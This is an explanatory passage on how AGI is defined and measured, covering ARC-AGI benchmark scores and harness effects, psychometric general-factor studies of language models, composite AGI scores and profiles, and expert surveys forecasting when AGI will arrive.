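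In December 2024, Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Paid online testers had averaged about 77%. Unlike earlier language models, o3 reasoned at length before answering, and the ARC Prize Foundation regards this as the point when such models first showed some ability to handle new problems.

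Version 2 came out in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People need about five minutes for each, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that people could solve, though the average tester scored about 60%. In May 2025, o3 scored about 3%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

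Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that makes progress on these puzzles without a neural network, by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for about $0.000035 each. The search is a fairly direct use of the idea that a pattern is a short description, although the program also has built-in pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge.

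### Games without instructions

In March 2026, version 3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. The player has to find out by acting, as in Legg and Hutter's environments.

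The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones, with mostly different mechanics. Except in some opening levels, a player pressing keys at random should succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

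A system's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions. If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches people on the first three of those levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it had used twice as many actions on those three levels, it would have scored 10%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer does not lower the score.

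ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and gave each game to ten of them. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it on their first try. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The newsletter writer Alberto gives a much higher figure for people, "more than 90%", in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

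The scores below are for the hidden, semi-private games.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | September 2026 | 99.9% |

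The early failures were often failures to combine facts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one of them, in which Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture.

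Astra was much better at this. It kept compact notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. At least for these games, this contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would still use fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

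### Which system took the test?

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model, run in two different harnesses.

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 percentage points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

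OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

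This explanation fits an odd result for Astra, which scored 35.2% in the standard harness with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little. A model that can't reason in private may write more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps.

A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, but few people would blame their ability to learn rules. The adapter score is therefore probably the better estimate of what Astra can learn in a game when it has a working memory. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. On the standard score, Sol got 7.8% and Astra got 62.7%. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a gap that reflects both a better model and a better harness.

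Some harnesses contain much more than memory. ARC Prize built one with as much human knowledge of the public games as it could include, and the harness scored 95.3% on them, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Such a score mainly measures what the harness's developers knew about the games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

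According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers a harness off limits if someone made it for the benchmark or put information about the format into it, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to general-purpose software that performs suspiciously well. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Outsiders can't run the hidden games, so the higher score is presumably for the public ones, which the harness's developers could study.

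People also see the games as pictures, while models receive grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees and cites the 97.1% result, which Opus 4.6 achieved from the same numbers. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its history, and code can pick out shapes that are hard to notice in a list of digits. The result shows that a model can succeed with this format, but the format could still make success much harder.

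### Better learning or more practice?

ARC Prize believes that leading models had been trained on puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its most striking evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as numbers that stand for colours, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

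A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has already practised. Under Chollet's formula, such a model would have large priors and an easier generalisation problem, so its intelligence score would rise much less than its test score.

Version 3 makes this kind of preparation harder, but its format has been public since the preview in 2025. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became known. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.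 Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

The version 3 score has no term for priors, so it can't distinguish practice from quick learning. Suppose two people try a new game whose human baseline is 20 actions. One has played hundreds of puzzle games and finishes in 20, while the other has hardly played any and takes 40. The first scores 100% and the second 25%, although the second may be the better learner. Comparing a model with the public has the same problem, since nobody knows how many similar games each has encountered.

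Prior knowledge can also mislead models. GPT-5.5 guessed that one game might be *Breakout*, because it seemed to have bricks at the top and a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. Across the recorded games, models also misidentified games as *Tetris*, *Pong* and *Frogger*.

Memorised answers can't explain most of the rise in version 3 scores, because the player must still discover each hidden game's rules. Practice may well have taught the models good habits, such as trying every key once and recording what changed. These habits help a system adapt, but perhaps only to similar games. The Witness results are evidence of such a limit for Opus 5, but they aren't evidence about Astra either way. Astra found the rules of 55 hidden games in fewer moves than most people.

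### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays. Whatever it learns about a game is in its notes and preserved reasoning, which it rereads before each move. Some people would say such a model only processes a longer prompt and hasn't learned anything.

Most definitions based on adaptation don't support this objection. Legg and Hutter consider only behaviour, and Astra's behaviour changes in response to what it discovers. Xu requires performance to improve and the system's internal state to change, and both happen if the system includes its stored context. The objection works only if the weights alone count as the system, and then it is hard to explain why play is so much better on the tenth move than on the first when the weights are the same.

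Learning by updating weights doesn't guarantee better adaptation. A small neural network won the 2025 preview competition for version 3 with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, but relied on trying many actions to find a winning combination. On version 2, though, test-time training helped a model with only 4 billion parameters win the 2025 competition with 24%.

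One model can also pass what it has learned to another through text. The software company Agno reports that Gemini Flash scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, and that it used a third as many output tokens with the notes. Because GPT-5.6 had done the exploring, a tester would have to remove the notes to measure how well Gemini Flash learns.

Whether a model learns in its prompt or its weights matters more when learning takes a long time. A game lasts minutes and its rules fit in a page of notes, but an apprentice plumber learns for years, and much of what she learns is hard to write down. A model that relies on its context has to fit everything it learns into a limited space, and it starts the next session with nothing unless software has saved its notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that does this and labels each saved rule with a confidence from 1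 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether any of this is enough to learn a trade. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in a psychometric assessment that tested this ability directly.

### Have the goalposts moved?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, although others do. It says it made clear at launch that saturating version 3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Chollet reviewed the statement before publication. The statement repeats the March paper's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and that its next test may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

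Critics could understandably accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. It has released three tests, and each new one came after or shortly before machines mastered the previous one. When version 3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as an alarm for AGI, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, but this was not treated as a sign that AGI had arrived.

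The reply is that the definition has stayed much the same since 2019 and only the tests have changed. Chollet promised progress, and ARC Prize agrees that it has happened. Passing one set of games could not be enough, because no finite set could show that a system can acquire *any* human skill. ARC Prize also describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so the tests have to change as the gap does.

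This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it leaves the definition without a clear criterion for when AGI has been achieved. In December 2024, Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. People could still disagree about when that has happened, because there may be such a task that nobody has thought of yet. A test of open-ended innovation would depart from this standard if ordinary people also found it hard, since a machine that failed it might be no worse at innovating than most people.

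### What a precise score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 is far more precise than universal intelligence, because two testers who run the same model in the same harness should get nearly the same score. ARC Prize achieved this precision by narrowing "any environment" to one family of turn-based games on a small grid, with no randomness, conversation or lasting consequences.

Even this precision depends on choices that have little to do with the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later changed it to the upper median. Its reported launch score for Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, which moved Opus from third place to first. Both scores are tiny, but near the top of the scale the choice of harness made a difference of 37 percentage points.

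Whether Astra plays these games "as efficiently as a human can" also depends on which resource is counted. Astra is more efficient than most people in its use of actions, but much less efficient in its use of money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra cost about $475 per game in the standard harness and $340 in the adapter.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that version 1 detected the arrival of reasoning models and that progress on version 2 matched the rise of useful coding agents. Version 3 scores have so far been a weaker guide to other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% even though, by OpenAI's account, it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Its score on the games badly understated its abilities, largely because the harness discarded its reasoning.

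## Psychometric evidence on breadth of ability

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score has so far been a poor predictor of its other abilities. People's scores on different mental tests predict one another much better. Someone with a large vocabulary will usually be better than average at mentally rotating shapes or repeating a list of numbers, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Several researchers have therefore used methods from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, to find out how general AI systems are.

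### Why a short test works for people

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists analyse these correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain them. The largest is the g factor, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

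If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5 and g were all they shared, people's total scores on ten tests would correlate at about 0.95 with g and at about 0.67 with their scores on an eleventh test. A few hours of testing can therefore predict untested abilities fairly well.

Real tests come close to this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which independently designed sets of tests produced g factors that correlated above 0.95. It also cites evidence that g predicts job performance, education and health, which makes g fruitful in Carnap's sense.

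Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with the g factor at the top. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, such as visual processing and short-term memory, and each covers several narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target. These abilities tend to be correlated, but a person can still be much better at some than at others.

Two of the broad abilities resemble the two families of AGI definitions. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is close to adaptation. Comprehension-knowledge is the ability to understand and communicate the knowledge of one's culture, which is a kind of competence. Since people who are good at one are usually good at the other, psychologists can often measure general ability without deciding which matters more. This correlation may not hold in machines.

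Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would correlate without any such energy if each test drew on many small mental processes and shared some of them with other tests. Others think that having one ability helps people develop others, as when a good reader learns more history. All three explanations are consistent with the correlations, and a short test is useful whichever one is right.

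### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar factor in AI by treating each language model like a person taking a set of tests. In March 2024 they collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, so the main analysis used only 591. The twelve tests were meant to cover four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge.

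The researchers found that the models' scores correlated positively and that a general factor explained much of the variation. They also found a narrower factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

A general factor doesn't show what the tests measure. HellaSwag, one of the tests for fluid reasoning, describes a situation, such as a woman trying to wash a dog, and asks which of four continuations is most plausible. Language models train by predicting how text continues, so a good score could come from practice at a very similar task. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only "achievement", meaning acquired expertise.

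Later studies with newer models also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but most scores were missing because developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks and early models predate the newer benchmarks. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science.

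| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date |

These percentages are higher than the 40 to 50% in people, but this doesn't mean that models are more general. Newer models are better at almost everything, and that alone makes scores correlate, much as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Krakauer adjusted for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The main factor then explained 77% of the variation, so models that did well for their time on one task still tended to do so on the others. Shared training data and developers' efforts to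 do well on the same well-known benchmarks could each explain part of this.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the drop to specialisation, as companies began to train models in different ways and give them tools. The figure for the period after September 2024 is 64%, but it covers only four of the benchmarks and four models, and he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

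The sample of seven models is small too, so one unusual model can change the result considerably. Saturation could also explain part of the drop. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the differences in their scores are partly noise, which lowers correlations.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker. After removing the general factor, he finds an average correlation of −0.24 between the five benchmarks and infers that models improve at some tasks partly at the expense of others. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. If one remainder is high, others must be low, and this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science, and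 school arithmetic with coding, so models may well differ in which of these pairs they favour.

Factor analysis has a more basic limitation as a test of generality. It works with differences between the members of a group, so it can't show that all of them lack an ability. In a group of people who were all blind, researchers might find a strong general factor but no sign that anyone lacked sight. Similarly, if no model can remember a conversation from the day before, every model scores zero on a test of that ability, and the test adds nothing to the analysis.

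A short test can indicate broad ability in people partly because nearly all of them share the same basic abilities. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. A model's scores on a few written exams predict its scores on other written exams fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence of its other abilities.

### Generality without a comparison group

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed defining AGI by these correlations. Psychologists find general intelligence at every level of human ability, so Gignac and Szodorai argue that AGI should not mean human-level ability. Under their definition, a group of very weak models could show AGI if the models that did better on one task also did better on others. This keeps the psychologists' meaning of "general", but it describes a group of systems, so it can't be used to judge a single machine on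 its own.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a measure of generality that doesn't depend on a population. Because a system with limited resources can't succeed at everything, they define generality as success across all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty, and they treat capability as a separate quantity.

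In this invented example, two systems each solve half of a set of tasks:

| Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 100% | 50% |
| Easy | 100% | 50% |
| Hard | 0% | 50% |
| Very hard | 0% | 50% |

System A is more general because it can do every task up to a certain difficulty. System B fails many very easy tasks and solves many very hard ones, as one would expect from a collection of specialised programs. A child could likewise be as general as an adult but much less capable.

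This separates two things that a single average mixes, but testers need a scale of difficulty before they can use it. If they base the scale on what people find easy or hard, walking counts as easier than chess, so a chess computer that can't walk looks extremely uneven. If they base it on how much computation a task needs, people may look uneven instead.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a test for individual AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory.

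They chose ten abilities based on the theory and gave each one 10% of the total. Their results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are as follows:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition and correct usage | 6% | 10% |
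| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, other people's beliefs, planning and adaptation | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
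| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4, with ten of those points coming from vision and hearing. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this deficit perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. In this category's tests, a system must recall, for example, the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft it read the day before, or an accounting format a colleague explained earlier in the week.

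The component called adaptation is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth only 1% of the total. One test of it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards without knowing whether to go by colour, shape or number. The tester says only whether each choice was right, and sometimes changes the rule without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation and only two of the four percentage points for induction, the ability to find the principle behind a series of examples.

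A system that could neither adapt to feedback nor store anything new would lose 11 percentage points and could still score 89%. The thousand-trade system might therefore appear close to AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, so their definition requires some ability to learn. The fast learner would also fail at first, because it would lack the knowledge, literacy and mathematics that make up 30% of the score.

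A well-educated adult might not score 100%. The sample questions ask about Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and the value of an integral, and many graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree implies. They report no scores for a sample of adults. GPT-5 earned 57% of the available marks, which doesn't necessarily mean it has 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

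The percentage score is also less precise than it looks. The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but it does not fix a set of questions. Graders assess the system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues see the lack of a fixed set as an advantage, because a developer can train a model to pass known questions without giving it the underlying ability. They are probably right, but two careful graders could still reach different totals and disagree about whether a system near the threshold has met it.

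In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Comparable scores for that year's models do not seem to be available, and the best systems may no longer score zero where GPT-5 did. For example, GPT-6 Astra would probably do better on the card-sorting test, since it has succeeded at discovering the rules of unfamiliar games.

### Combining ten scores into one

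Each ability is worth 10% of the total, so GPT-5's results can be written as scores out of 100: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one score is 0.

The arithmetic mean lets high scores offset low ones. This is reasonable if long-term memory storage is independent of the other abilities, just as a student who fails one subject can still have a good average. But if the other abilities depend on memory storage, the zero score matters much more, and the mean overstates the system's overall ability.

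Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that includes both kinds of mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. A system with scores of 50 and 50 gets 50 on all three. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 on the arithmetic mean, 30 on the geometric mean and 18 on the harmonic mean.

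Fourati averages the result over every value of p from −1 to 1, which is the same as measuring the area under a curve. A system does well on this coherence-based measure only if it has no serious weaknesses.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based score | 7% | 24% |

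Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than the score Hendrycks and colleagues now give. His geometric mean of 16% is more surprising, since a zero among GPT-5's scores should make it 0. He replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and the result depends heavily on which number he uses. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 0.0001 gives a geometric mean of about 15, while 0.01 gives about 24 and 1 gives about 39. No memory test is accurate enough to distinguish between these three replacement values.

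A small improvement in the weakest ability can also greatly change the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30. This would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean from 0 to about 54. The larger increase makes sense if poor storage was limiting the other abilities. However, the geometric mean would rise just as much if musical judgement were the ability that improved from 0 to 30.

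The way testers divide up abilities also matters, because a measure that heavily penalizes any zero is only as reliable as the decision about which abilities to score separately. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, and GPT-5 scored 0 on storage and 40 on retrieval. If the two were combined into a single ability with a score of 20, the arithmetic mean of the nine scores would be about 61. The geometric mean would be about 54 instead of 0, even though GPT-5 itself would be no different.

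As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on version 2 of ARC-AGI (10% and 18% in two configurations). GPT-4's score of 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This evidence is weak because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, and ARC-AGI scores rose to about 90% within a year of his paper.

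He also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, slightly below its arithmetic mean of about 72%. GPT-5.1 had much lower scores on some tests, including 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult contest problems. That one result lowers GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from about 28% to about 11%.

Most adults would presumably also score close to zero on MathArena Apex, yet few people would call them less general for it. Forgetting every conversation overnight is a very different kind of failure, but the formula treats the two alike because it has no term for difficulty, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make central to their definition. A coherence-based measure therefore makes most sense when every test covers something an ordinary adult can do.

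Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

### Profiles instead of a score

In Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten faculties and presenting the results as a profile, with no overall score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

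Burnell and colleagues give learning a much more prominent place than the AGI Score gives adaptation. They divide learning into six abilities that a system should have: forming concepts, connecting events that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others, improving a skill through practice, and picking up new language. They add that a truly adaptive system should also retain what it learns over time, whereas many current systems learn only during training or within a conversation. A profile would show that a system cannot learn, even if it excelled at mathematics.

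To build a profile, testers would first give the system many tasks, each targeting a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and developers should not see them in advance. An independent group should check the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

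This procedure would fix two weaknesses that Burnell and colleagues see in earlier work: incomplete coverage of human cognition and poor comparisons with people. So far, they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. The parts of the framework that differ most from ordinary benchmarks are the hardest to put into practice, because good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

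They also leave open which profile would count as AGI. One of their examples is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. People who would meet this standard are fairly rare, even though each score need only be slightly above the median. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024.

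Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind humans" means below the median, most people don't match it either. A lower threshold, such as the tenth percentile on every faculty, would exclude far fewer people and still exclude a system that cannot learn. But the framework does not specify a threshold, and anyone who proposed the tenth percentile would have to justify it.

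### What tests made for people can show about machines

GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 100% if mathematics had all the weight and 0% if memory storage did. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. The choice matters less for deciding whether a system is AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under any weights. It mainly affects claims about how close a system is to AGI and how quickly it is improving.

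A more difficult problem is whether a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Repeating a list of digits is a reasonable test of a person's short-term memory, but a recording device can do it perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately to reduce this problem, so that a system can't easily use one ability to make up for another. They use the term "capability contortions" for tricks such as putting a whole project's documents into a model's prompt because the model can't store them in long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and stops working once a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

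Burnell and colleagues are more willing to accept such substitutes. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure how well it keeps track of information, however it does so. A model with software that saves and retrieves notes might then do much better on memory than the model alone. Krakauer similarly compares testing such a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

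But tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system searches the internet for the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory of history. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't test memory. For an adaptation definition, a reasonable compromise would be to allow notes that the system wrote itself and exclude information that someone else prepared. A system would then get credit for what it had learned, whether it stored it in its weights or in a file.

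Companies may also have trained a model on the test questions or on very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or substituting similar ones, which should expose a model that has memorised answers. These changes are less likely to expose a model that has practised thousands of problems of the same type, as probably happened with the early ARC-AGI puzzles. The private tests that Burnell and colleagues propose are safer, at least until developers learn their format.

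Both frameworks use people as their standard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and particular cultures, and that they leave out physical skill. Burnell and colleagues expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit a list based on human psychology, and note that some can already perceive their surroundings with lasers. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues more broadly that every definition of AGI includes value judgements about which achievements count.

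This is a serious objection to using either framework to define intelligence in general, but it matters less if the aim is to test whether a machine has the mental abilities of an educated person. Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human abilities are not truly general, an employer who wants to know whether a system can replace an office worker still has good reason to ask whether it can remember last week's instructions.

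## Surveys and forecasts: how the wording of AGI moves the date

Most people who survey experts about AGI ask roughly that employer's question, when machines will be able to do people's work. The answers range from the next few years to the end of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s, while the latest large survey it covers has a median of 2047. Different beliefs about AI and different wordings of the question each account for some of this spread.

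Stricter wording describes a harder event, which should come later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about "all tasks that humans are currently paid to do". The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it would be able to automate 99% of them within 50 years. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points moved the date from about 2043 to about 2068. These answers are consistent, because the last few tasks may well be the hardest.

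Survey respondents sometimes give very different dates for two descriptions of nearly the same event. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has found this framing effect in all four of its surveys, with a gap of more than 50 years each time.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about the full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore any part of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

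| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third and compares it with the earlier ones. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

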